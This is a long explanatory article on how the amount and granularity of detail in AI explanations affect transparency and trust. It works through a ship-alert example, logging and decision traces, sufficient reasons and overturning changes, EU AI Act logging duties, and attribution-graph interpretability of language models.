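# How the amount of detail in AI explanations affects transparency and trustworthiness

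## What the scale and granularity of an explanation are

An explanation of an AI decision is an understandable account of why a system produced a particular output, such as why a bank's software turned down a loan or why a diagnostic program suggested a rare disease. Many AI systems perform enormous numbers of numerical operations, and someone who looked at every one would still not know why the bank refused the loan. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) look for ways to turn those operations into reasons a person can follow.

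An explanation can run to thousands of lines or to a single sentence. A short one takes less time to read but may omit what the reader needs to know. Scale and granularity describe how detailed an explanation is. Scale is how much it contains, counted in causes, steps, rules or words. Granularity is the size of the units it uses, which range from very fine ones, such as single calculations, to coarser ones, such as rules, input features (measurable properties of the case, such as a ship's speed) and goals.

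### One alert, explained three ways

Take an invented monitoring system that watches ships and flags illegal fishing. It raises an alert when a ship is fishing and is in a closed area. It infers fishing from low speed plus a zigzag track, or from a radio report. It infers that the ship is in a closed area from the ship's position, a zone map and a date in the closed season. As a formula:

alert = ((low speed AND zigzag track) OR radio report) AND (position AND zone map AND date)

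One morning all six facts hold for a certain ship, and the system flags it. A full record of the decision has ten lines, six for the facts and four for the inferences:

1. The ship's speed is low.
2. The ship's track is a zigzag.
3. There is a radio report of the ship fishing.
4. The ship's position is point P.
5. On the zone map, point P lies in a seasonal closure zone.
6. The date is in the closed season.
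7. Low speed and a zigzag track mean fishing, so the ship is fishing.
8. A radio report of fishing means fishing, so the ship is fishing.
9. Position, zone map and date put the ship in a closed area.
10. A ship that is fishing in a closed area triggers an alert.

A record like this, of the steps a system took to reach a result, is called a trace. A list of causes is shorter: "Low speed, zigzag track, radio report, position, zone map, date in the closed season." A single sentence can be slightly shorter than the list: "The system flagged the ship because it was fishing in a closed area."

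| Explanation | Facts of the case | Inference steps | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 6 | 4 | 94 |
| List of causes | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| One sentence | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The list gives every fact but leaves out the logic, including the "or", so nobody could tell from it that the alert would have gone off without the radio report. The sentence states only the last inference, without any of the facts.

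In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) worked with Consensus, a reasoning system that can detect illegal fishing from ships' tracking signals and written reports. In one of their scenarios, the system flags a ship called the Sea Witch. The shorter explanation is that an aerial patrol saw the Sea Witch and another ship, the Fox Carrier, at almost the same spot, that the patrol's pictures showed turtles on board, and that the Sea Witch had no authorisation to transfer fish. The longer one adds that the two ships were less than 500 metres apart, that both had been stationary for over three hours, that the Fox Carrier was a refrigerated cargo ship, and that all this happened more than 40 kilometres from shore. It also includes three definitions, one of which counts the unauthorised transfer of a catch between ships as a form of illegal fishing, something few readers would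 guess from the label.

### Counting size

Blom and colleagues measure an explanation by the number of causes in it, and note that researchers have not agreed on a single definition of simplicity. The number depends on what counts as a cause. The full record of the ship alert has six causes if only the starting facts count, and eight if the intermediate conclusions, "fishing" and "in a closed area", are included.

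Steps and rules are easy to confuse. The ship example has four steps and four rules because each inference applies a different rule. A system that applied one rule to fifty successive position reports would take fifty steps, but an explanation of it could contain just that one rule. Other researchers count mechanisms, the links by which one thing causes another. Zemla and other psychologists, whose work Blom and colleagues summarise, counted the mechanisms in everyday explanations from sites such as Wikipedia and measured the length of the text.

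Word count is the easiest measure to get and probably the least informative. In Blom and colleagues' study, the short explanation of a blizzard forecast for Alaska names four weather conditions in 24 words. The long version takes about 300 words to name the same four, because it restates each forecast as a conclusion and then joins the conclusions one at a time. The only new information in it is a footnote with the rule for predicting blizzards.

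### Why scale and granularity vary separately

In the ship example, the list of causes and the one-sentence explanation differ in length by only one word, but the list gives input facts and the sentence gives conclusions. A much shorter explanation can also be finer than a longer one. "At 04:10 the ship's speed was 2.6 knots, under the 4-knot threshold" is short and very fine, since it is a single comparison of two numbers. A whole page about the same alert could explain that closures protect spawning fish, that the system compares what ships are doing with where they are, and that it would have ignored this ship if it had only been passing through or had been fishing in open waters, without mentioning that the ship's speed was measured.

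In a study that Blom and colleagues describe, Bechlivanidis and others separated scale from granularity by varying the granularity of an explanation while keeping the number of causes fixed. The concrete and abstract explanations contained the same three key facts, but the abstract one worded them more generally. The joint ISO/IEC technical specification on explainability (2025) likewise lists "completeness" and "depth" as separate properties.

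Scale and granularity are still linked, because describing the same reasoning in finer units takes more units. Unless the original was padded like the blizzard text, shortening an explanation means covering less of the reasoning or describing it in coarser units, and both have drawbacks.

### Soundness and completeness

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) describes these losses with two terms from formal logic, soundness and completeness, and varies them separately in a study of a music recommender. Soundness is how true each part of an explanation is to the system it describes ("nothing but the truth"). An explanation loses soundness if it presents a few simple rules when the recommender adds up weighted scores. Completeness is how much of the system's reasoning the explanation covers ("the whole truth"). An explanation loses completeness if it shows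 only five listeners with similar tastes when the recommender draws on fifteen.

For the ship, a list without the zone map is sound but incomplete. The statement "the system flags any ship that moves slowly in a closed area" is unsound, because low speed counts only when the ship also follows a zigzag track. Many authors call soundness "faithfulness" or "fidelity", though Kulesza and colleagues use "fidelity" for soundness and completeness together.

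ISO/IEC allow the word "explanation" for both a "rationale" and a "justification". A rationale identifies causes that actually affected the decision, while a justification gives information sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not the system used it. Suppose the ship software tests speed and track first and stops looking for signs of fishing once that rule succeeds. Then "a radio report reached us, and the ship was in a closed area" would justify the alert, but it would be a false account of what the software did. A justification may be enough for an operator deciding whether to send a patrol boat, but an engineer looking for a fault in the software needs a rationale.

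### Transparency, trust and trustworthiness

Transparency is how much people can find out about what a system did and why. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025), a study of air traffic controllers, uses the word more narrowly to mean revealing a system's internal processes, and uses "explainability" to mean making those processes and their outputs understandable. By these definitions, a tool that predicts aircraft conflicts can be transparent without being explainable if its makers disclose a neural network too complex for controllers to understand. If the makers keep the tool's logic secret but it warns of "converging flight paths at 30,000 feet in five minutes", it can be explainable but not transparent.

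The broader sense suits questions about length better because it depends on what people can find out. A ship's captain may learn nothing from a ten-thousand-line trace that an engineer would find very informative.

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system. Trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that trust, and ISO/IEC define it as the ability to meet people's expectations in a way that someone can verify. If the zone map in the ship example were two years out of date, the one-sentence explanation would read the same, and an operator who believed it would be trusting an alert that did not deserve it. A longer explanation that gave the map's date would rightly lower the operator's trust. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) similarly notes that an explanation that warns of a malfunction will not raise the user's trust. Designers should aim for appropriate reliance,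 which means that users accept a system's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

### Who reads explanations

Four kinds of reader matter most, and each has a different job to do.

Engineers build and repair the system. If it flags ships that are only waiting for a pilot, they need something close to the trace to find the step that went wrong. Blom and colleagues think that the traces from Consensus suit an engineer looking for bugs, but that operators cannot easily interpret them.

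Operators supervise or use the system at work and can accept, reject or correct its output. For the ship alert, the operator has to decide, before the ship leaves, whether to send a patrol boat. Details that bear on that decision help the operator, such as a radio report that may be about a different ship.

Investigators work after something has gone wrong. They have more time than the operator did, and they need to establish the order of events, including what the operator saw and did. EASA therefore asks manufacturers to record enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs leading up to an accident.

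Decision subjects are the people about whom the system decides, like a loan applicant or, here, the ship's captain. They may want to contest the decision or avoid another like it. ISO/IEC suggest that an explanation for them can focus on the inputs they control, and can put comprehension ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. This is a large concession, because an explanation limited to the ship's speed and course, which the captain controls, could leave out a mistake in the map.

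The same person's need for explanation can also change with the task. Fennedy and colleagues asked eight licensed air traffic controllers about an imagined AI tool that proposes ways to keep aircraft apart. All eight said they would need explanations when writing a report, and seven said they would need them when justifying a decision to a supervisor. They were less likely to want one when the tool's advice matched their own assessment. Answers from eight people about a hypothetical tool are weak evidence, but they suggest that the task matters at least as much as the job title.

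This makes it risky to assign a granularity to each profession. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) assigns coarse explanations to general users and regulators, medium ones to subject-matter experts, and fine ones to developers. EASA, itself a regulator, groups certification authorities with the engineers and investigators who want a very detailed view of a system's inner workings. A regulator writing general policy might well be served by coarse explanations, but one who has to approve a particular system for use in aircraft needs more detail.

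### Three tests for an explanation

EASA's concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024) defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an AI application produces its results, "with the appropriate level of detail and with appropriate timing". The definition does not specify what counts as appropriate, and EASA warns that the wording may change as research progresses. A proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, extends the guidance to systems that operate with the human user at a distance or absent. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that the level of explanation "should be fit for the safety and operational context", but again gave no figure for length or timing.

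The definition does, however, suggest three questions to ask of an explanation of any size:

- Can the reader understand it? A fair check is whether the reader can work out what the system would do in a slightly different case. Someone who has understood the ship alert knows that it would stand even if the radio report turned out to be false.
- Does the reader accept it? This follows less directly from EASA's wording. People are likely to set aside information that strikes them as unreliable or irrelevant, and EASA expects explanations to help build users' trust. But people can accept an unsound explanation too, so acceptance is worth having only where the explanation is sound and the system's output deserves it.
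- Does it come in time? EASA notes that the time available depends on who is asking. An investigator can spend a week on the ten-line record and the sensor data behind it, while an operator with several other alerts on the screen may have time only for the sentence.

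## The complete record of a decision

Anyone could check the ten-line trace of the ship alert by hand in a few minutes. Many current AI systems rely on neural networks, which don't leave a record that is as easy to read.

### What a full trace contains

In a rule-based system, a trace consists of premises (the facts of the case), rules and intermediate conclusions. It must also show which premises and which rule led to each conclusion, so that a reader can work backwards from the alert. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Mallard, an experimental air traffic control program. Its design ties each instruction to the condition that triggered it and to the larger manoeuvre it belongs to. A controller who wonders why an aircraft turned left can look up the condition, such as a sideways separation of more than five nautical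 miles, and the manoeuvre the turn was part of.

Even with rules, someone has to decide where a "complete" record stops. Before Mallard commits to a plan, it simulates up to an hour of traffic. It also tests for different winds, slow pilot responses and a 15-minute loss of radio contact, and rejects plans that would cause new conflicts. It repeats this every few seconds. An investigator who asked why it didn't tell the aircraft to climb instead would also need the rejected plans and the simulations that ruled them out. Including all of those would make the record far longer than a list of the instructions and their triggers.

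A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers, with no such rules to list. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight (a number set during training), adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation, which goes on to the next layer. A full trace of one decision lists the inputs and every activation up to the output. None of these numbers comes with a label like "fishing" or "in a closed area".

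### How large the record gets

Take a small network with 10 inputs, three hidden layers of 100 units each and one output, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. It has this many weights, ignoring biases (constants that many networks add to each unit's sum):

(10 × 100) + (100 × 100) + (100 × 100) + (100 × 1) = 21,100

Each decision produces 100 + 100 + 100 + 1 = 301 computed values. The weights stay the same between decisions, so an archive needs only one copy of them, plus the 10 inputs and 301 computed values for each decision. At four bytes per value, the computed values for a million decisions take up about 1.2 gigabytes, so storage is no obstacle for a network of this size. But most readers can't interpret 301 unlabelled numbers, and there are far more separate paths through the network than computed values.

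The archive could even leave out the 301 values. The same inputs and weights give the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences, so an engineer can regenerate the trace on request. This requires the exact weights used at the time. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) notes that models increasingly keep learning after deployment, so each record also has to identify the model version.

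Large language models are far bigger. The model card for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, lists 1.6 trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights. The model uses 49 billion of these parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), which is about 2.3 million times as many weights as the small network has. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists 61 layers. If a trace recorded only 7,168 values per layer, the model's basic width, it would contain 437,248 values per token. Someone reading one value a second without stopping would need five days to read them all. The true total is several times higher because every layer also computes many values internally. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is larger still, with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

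Researchers have to build more software to find out what such values mean. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes (110 million gigabytes) of data to make Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools for inspecting its Gemma 3 models. The largest of those models has 27 billion parameters, while the tools together have more than a trillion. These figures are for a whole toolkit, so they don't show what logging one decision would require, but they give an idea of how much work it takes to interpret the values once researchers have them.

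### What complete records are good for

A full record is attractive mainly because nobody has to guess in advance which details will matter. Beaudouin and colleagues illustrate this with a partly self-driving car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. The car's crash recorder, or "black box", needs to store detailed information on every part of the car's decision-making, because the fault could be in any part. The driver supervising the car needs to know only that it has not recognised the cyclist, so that she can brake, and the full recording would be useless to her in the second or two she has. Engineers could work out what the driver needed to know from the recording, but they could not find the fault or reconstruct the recording from that one fact.

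A trace is most useful for debugging when its steps have meanings, as in the ship example, because an engineer can read it line by line until one is wrong. Neural networks are harder to debug this way. Beaudouin and colleagues mention an image classifier that can mistake a dog for a wolf because of snow in the picture. The activations would contain the effect of the snow, but an engineer would need another tool to find it, such as a saliency map, which scores each part of an image by how strongly it affects the output. The engineer would then have to check the training photographs to learn why snow counted as evidence of a wolf, because a trace of one decision starts from the finished weights and doesn't show how training produced them.

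Auditors of AI systems often need data on many cases more than they need detail about each one. For example, an auditor could find out whether a face recognition system fails more often on darker skin from a few facts about each of several thousand attempts, but not from a complete trace of a single attempt.

Records also let engineers repeat a decision, and then repeat it with something changed. For example, an engineer could rerun the ship alert without the radio report. Repeating a language model's answer usually takes more than the question and the model version. Most language models pick their words partly at random, so the record also has to include the random numbers they used.

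What investigators can learn after an accident depends on design choices made years earlier. In *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) write that the possible need for "post-mortem explanations" should shape how engineers design an autonomous system. They also think the vast majority of failures come from mistakes by the people and organisations around the system. They give no figures for this, but if they are right, even a perfect trace of the software would not show the cause of many accidents.

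### What recording costs

Beaudouin and colleagues say logging is one of the most straightforward ways to explain decisions afterwards, but very costly. They cite a proposal by Winfield and Jirotka to fit robots and other autonomous systems with a version of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and the machine's internal state. In a self-driving car, such a recorder could hold only the last three hours of driving. That is probably enough to investigate most crashes, but not a complaint about something the car did last week.

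Privacy can limit how much is recorded more strictly than storage does. Some European countries made telecom companies keep connection records for up to two years to help the police. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the directive behind these rules because it interfered too much with people's right to privacy. Logs of AI decisions can contain much more revealing material, such as faces, medical images or bank transactions.

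Deleting the data also causes problems. Beaudouin and colleagues describe automatic border gates at airports that compare a traveller's face with the passport photo. European data protection principles generally call for such gates to keep no personal data, including the reason why a face failed to match. A traveller the gate turns away may then have no way to find out why, and researchers cannot easily test whether the gates work worse for people with some skin colours.

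### Logging duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. High-risk systems include those for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and AI in certain regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it performs in use.

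A log of "events" records much less than a full trace. The Act gives a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input data led to a match, and who verified the results. A company could meet all four requirements without recording why the system matched two faces. The list also leaves out searches that found nothing, so the minimum would not be enough to study the people the system missed.

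Providers are the companies that develop high-risk systems or have them developed. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 19* page, they must keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A lender whose credit-scoring system goes into service in 2027 and stays much the same might therefore never come under the duty.

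### Would publishing everything make a system transparent?

A company could publish its code, its weights and a full trace of every decision without making those decisions transparent, because transparency depends on what people can find out from this material. For example, anyone with enough computing power can download DeepSeek's V4-Pro and calculate every activation behind an answer, but they will still not know why the model gave that answer.

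Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, argue that having access to information about a system is not the same as understanding it. They list ten limitations of using transparency to hold systems to account. One is that disclosing too much information can hide the important part, sometimes deliberately, as when an organisation answers a request for its records by printing hundreds of reams of paper. Another is that systems change, so even the source code, training data and test data together would only describe a system as it was at one moment.

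Google's photo app is a persuasive example of how full access to a system can fail to explain its errors. In 2015 the app labelled Black people as gorillas, and the engineers could not say precisely where the problem was, even though they had total access to the system. An outsider with the same files would hardly have done better. The argument is weaker for systems that work by rules than for neural networks like Google's. Beaudouin and colleagues point out that a person with enough time can follow the logic of a decision tree (a branching series of tests), at least until it has hundreds or thousands of branches.

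The usual reply is that most people never have to read the records themselves. Most bank customers don't read the bank's accounts, but they benefit because auditors do. *Transparent to whom?*, a 2018 article on algorithmic accountability, concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience, and a small audience of experts could be enough. Relying on experts would also answer one of Ananny and Crawford's complaints, that transparency burdens individuals with finding and interpreting information.

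Experts can only check what someone has kept, and another of Ananny and Crawford's examples supports keeping more. A program could calculate a stand-in for a person's race, use it, and hold it only in temporary memory. A freedom-of-information request would not reveal the value because no document would contain it, but a full trace would include it.

Giving records to experts is also safer than publishing them. Publication can expose personal data and trade secrets, and Beaudouin and colleagues note that criminals could use the details of a fraud detection system to get around it. The EU's amending regulation relies on expert access for systems supervised by the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The office can order companies to give it access to their AI systems, explain them and retain data, and it can appoint independent experts and auditors to help.

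Expertise and access were not enough in Google's case, so the power to demand explanations as well as access is important. The ship captain could reasonably leave the ten-line trace to an expert, who could check every line. How much of a large neural network an expert can check depends on how well tools such as Gemma Scope 2 turn its activations into something meaningful. The captain would also have to trust the expert, with no practical way to check the expert's work.

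## Listing the causal paths behind one decision

The ship's captain may not need a full trace and may ask only what caused the alert. The list of causes is shorter than the trace for the ship, but for a neural network it can be hundreds of times longer.

### Counting the paths

A causal path is a chain of causes that leads from one input, through intermediate steps, to the decision. We can list all the paths by working backwards from the decision to its direct causes, then to the causes of those, until every chain ends in an input. The direct causes of the ship alert are "fishing" and "in a closed area". Low speed, the zigzag track and the radio report lead to "fishing", while the position, zone map and date lead to "in a closed area". That makes six paths, such as "low speed → fishing → alert", compared with ten lines in the trace.

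In the small neural network with 21,100 weights, every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. A path can start at any of the 10 inputs and go through any of the 100 units in each of the three hidden layers before it reaches the output:

10 × 100 × 100 × 100 × 1 = 10,000,000

Someone reading one path per second without a break would need almost four months to finish the list. The list is so long because the same weights appear on many paths. The record contains each weight once, but a weight between the first two hidden layers lies on 1,000 paths. Adding a fourth hidden layer of 100 units would add 10,000 weights and multiply the number of paths by 100, to a billion.

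Some paths don't affect a particular decision. In many networks, a unit passes on positive sums and turns negative ones into zero, so a path through a unit at zero contributes nothing to the output. But even if half the units in each hidden layer were at zero, 1.25 million paths would remain. Some would raise the output and others would lower it, and a large effect could be the sum of thousands of tiny ones, so the strongest few paths might not explain much.

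### Sufficient reasons and overturning changes

An alternative is to ignore what happens inside the system and look only at which inputs the decision depended on. A sufficient reason is a smallest set of facts about a case that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. "Smallest" means that every fact in the set is needed, so one sufficient reason can still be longer than another. The ship alert has two:

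- low speed, zigzag track, position, zone map, date
- radio report, position, zone map, date

The counterpart is an overturning change, a smallest set of facts that could overturn the decision if they were different. The alert has five:

- position
- zone map
- date
- speed and radio report
- track and radio report

A change in speed isn't on the list by itself because the radio report would still have been enough to show that the ship was fishing. Being somewhere else is the only one of the five changes that was entirely up to the captain, since the others all involve the map, the date or someone else's radio report.

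Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, call sufficient reasons "abductive explanations" and overturning changes "contrastive explanations". The two kinds look unrelated, since one is about keeping a decision and the other about losing it, but every sufficient reason has at least one fact in common with every overturning change:

| Overturning change | Shared with the speed-and-track reason | Shared with the radio reason |
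|---|---|---|
| Position | Position | Position |
| Zone map | Zone map | Zone map |
| Date | Date | Date |
| Speed and radio report | Speed | Radio report |
| Track and radio report | Track | Radio report |

A sufficient reason and an overturning change must share at least one fact. Otherwise, someone could make the change while leaving every fact in the reason as it was. The change would then cancel the alert even though the reason guaranteed it, which is a contradiction.

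Ignatiev and colleagues proved something stronger, building on work on fault diagnosis from the 1980s. A set that has a member in common with every set in a list is a "hitting set" of that list. They showed that the sufficient reasons for a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its overturning changes, and the other way round. ("Minimal" again means that every member is needed.)

For example, a hitting set of the five changes must contain the position, the zone map and the date, because each of those is a change by itself. It must also contain either the radio report, which is in both remaining changes, or speed and track together. These options give the two sufficient reasons and no others. Conversely, the position, map or date alone hits both sufficient reasons, as does the radio report combined with either speed or track, which gives the five changes.

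The 2022 overview *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* concludes that an input appears in some sufficient reason exactly when it appears in some overturning change. If the system also recorded the colour of the ship's hull, the colour would appear in neither list, and an explanation could safely leave it out.

### How a program finds them all

Testing every possible set of facts would be slow. Six facts have only 64 subsets, but thirty have more than a billion. The link between the two lists allows a program to skip most of these subsets. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that programmers can use existing algorithms for analysing contradictory formulas with only minor changes.

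In a common design, the program builds both lists at once. It picks a smallest set of facts that includes at least one fact from every overturning change found so far and doesn't contain a known sufficient reason. It then uses a solver, software that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, to check whether the alert could be off while those facts stay fixed. If not, the set is a new sufficient reason. Otherwise, the other facts must contain a new overturning change. The program isolates it by restoring those facts one at a time, keeping each restoration only if the alert could still be off.

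For the ship, a run could go like this:

| Facts held fixed | Could the alert be off? | What the program has found |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Change: position |
| Position | Yes | Change: zone map |
| Position, map | Yes | Change: date |
| Position, map, date | Yes | Change: speed and report |
| Position, map, date, report | No | Sufficient reason |
| Position, map, date, speed | Yes | Change: track and report |
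| Position, map, date, speed, track | No | Sufficient reason |

Every set that hits all five changes now contains one of the two sufficient reasons, so the program stops. It needed seven of these checks, plus some smaller ones to isolate the changes.

The same approach works for neural networks if the solver can handle them. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), first collecting the changes that would overturn the decision is often more efficient than searching directly for the shortest sufficient reason. Finding the smallest hitting set is hard in the worst case, but modern solvers can do it in practice.

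### Why there can be billions of reasons

Suppose an alert requires ten conditions, and the system has two independent pieces of evidence for each. A sufficient reason consists of one piece of evidence for each condition, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sufficient reasons. With thirty conditions there are over a billion, although the system uses only 60 facts. An overturning change removes both pieces of evidence for one condition, so there are only ten such changes in the first case and thirty in the second.

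Audemard, Bellart and colleagues proved in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) that this kind of exponential growth can happen even in decision trees, which many people consider the easiest models to interpret. One of their trees classified images of handwritten digits, and a single image had 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons. Some of these reasons involved very different pixels, so a person shown only one could be misled about what the tree relied on.

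The trace of a decision tree is much shorter, since it consists of the tests on one branch, but it can include facts that weren't needed. In an example from the same paper, a tree tests four features to identify an orchid as a Cattleya, though two of them, fragrant flowers and the plant's growth pattern, would have been enough.

Audemard and colleagues suggest summarising the sufficient reasons by separating facts that appear in all of them from facts that appear in only some. A program can do this quickly for a decision tree without listing the reasons. For the ship, the position, zone map and date appear in both reasons, while speed, track and the radio report each appear in one. The summary is short, but it no longer shows that speed and track support the decision only in combination.

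The changes that would overturn the decision may be a better choice for decision trees. A program can find all of them in a reasonable time, because each branch that ends in the opposite answer gives at most one candidate. They also suit a person who wants to know what would have had to be different.

Neither list shows how the system reached its decision, because both depend only on which ships the system flags. A sufficient reason is therefore always a justification but not always a rationale.

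### Paths inside a language model

Researchers have to look inside a model to find the steps it actually took. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at the AI company Anthropic for mapping the causal paths behind one token of a language model's output. The map is called an attribution graph.

The model's own units are poorly suited to explaining its decisions because a single unit often responds to many unrelated things. The researchers so trained another network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate some of the model's layers using many more parts, called features. These features are internal to the network, unlike input features such as a ship's speed. Only a few are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024,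 had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token.

The transcoder then takes the place of the layers it imitates. In a small 18-layer test model, the resulting "replacement model" predicted the same next token as the original for only half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add corrections for the transcoder's errors and copy the original's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. The output then matches the original's exactly, but the replacement may still reach it by different steps.

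The graph's nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the possible output tokens, and "error nodes", which represent the corrections. Its edges are the direct effects of one node on another. For an edge that starts at a feature, the size of the effect is:

effect = activation of the source × weight from source to target

The edges leading into a feature add up to its total input, so the graph shows how much each source contributed.

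Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". To test this path in the original model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones. The model then answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had used Texas as an intermediate step.

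The graph also contains direct edges from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel paths in almost every prompt they studied. The explanation "The model worked out that Dallas is in Texas and recalled the capital" is therefore sound but incomplete.

### What pruning removes

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Nobody could follow all the paths through it, but a computer can add up their effects without listing them. Ameisen and colleagues first ignore whether each effect is positive or negative, and scale the effects so that those leading into each node add up to 1. They put the results in a table of numbers, or matrix, called A. Multiplying A by itself gives the combined strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, multiplying by A again gives the three-step paths, and so on. The total is:

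B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number 1. B measures how strongly each node influences the output through all paths combined. By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of this influence, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

They measure the loss with a completeness score, which is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features and tokens still in the graph. Error nodes and removed nodes count against it. For one prompt about an acronym, different pruning thresholds gave these results:

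| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The first cut removes 99 nodes (from 236 to 137) and lowers the score by 0.04, while the cut from 55 to 27 removes only 28 and lowers it by 0.12.

A stricter measure, the replacement score, counts only influence that the graph traces all the way back to the prompt. One graph scored 0.80 for completeness before pruning but only 0.61 for replacement. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports averages of 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement over 100 prompts, using a newer type of transcoder. The tests were different, so the two sets of scores can't be compared to measure progress, but even with the newer type, almost two-fifths of the influence starts at error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

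High scores don't guarantee that a graph is sound, because the replacement model could have learned a different way to get the same results. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by altering features in both the replacement model and the original model and comparing the effects. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* identifies one cause. In a toy model whose true steps were known, the transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with one-step links that gave the same output. A graph of the ship alert with this fault would connect low speed and the zigzag track directly to the alert, omitting the intermediate step "fishing".

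Shorter paths make the graphs easier to read, but they can also hide interactions between features. Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoder with a separate transcoder for each layer. On a question about capital cities, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones. In another graph, the separate transcoders showed seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into the first layer. Most of that chain was repetition, but the shorter graph also left out how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other along the way.

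### How often a graph is usable

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from the successes. The examples show that certain mechanisms exist, but not how common they are.

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers usually group related features by hand into "supernodes", such as one for everything to do with Texas, and draw a simple diagram of those. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these diagrams, which leave out necessary but boring parts, such as features that only recognise a maths problem. The completeness scores therefore apply to a much larger graph than the one most readers see.

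According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours. Tests to confirm that understanding take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the time at a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. These times are acceptable for research or a serious investigation, but far too long for explaining each of a bank's loan decisions.

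Some graphs leave out the main reason for a decision. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it answered "B" because of the "B" in the question. The graph didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that depended on attention patterns, which the method copies but doesn't explain. In another case, the model refused a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malicious software. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a model may answer a question because something has switched off its "can't answer" features.

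Other researchers have been able to work on these problems since Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for making the graphs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that process images, but still relies on human experts to work out the final paths.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model do the grouping, which cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a larger one. They tested this on a small Google model's graphs for 100 questions like the one about Dallas, and the language model found the intermediate step in 97. In two of the other three, the step was in the graph but the language model missed it.

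These were easy questions with a known structure. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show how the model calculated. Patel and colleagues also used the method to search graphs of 1,000 Wikipedia sentences for surprising behaviour. A language model narrowed them down to ten, and the researchers found two of those interesting. In one, features for rivers were active in a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North", before the model had written anything about water. The model then wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". Automation reduces the work of grouping, but it can't supply information missing from the graph, such as the reasons for the attention patterns.

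### What one case leaves out

A list of causes for one decision can be accurate and still reveal little about the system. Suppose a second monitoring system works like the first but also flags every ship that switches off its tracking signal. For a ship with its signal on, both systems have the same two sufficient reasons and the same five overturning changes, so the captain could not discover the extra rule from the lists.

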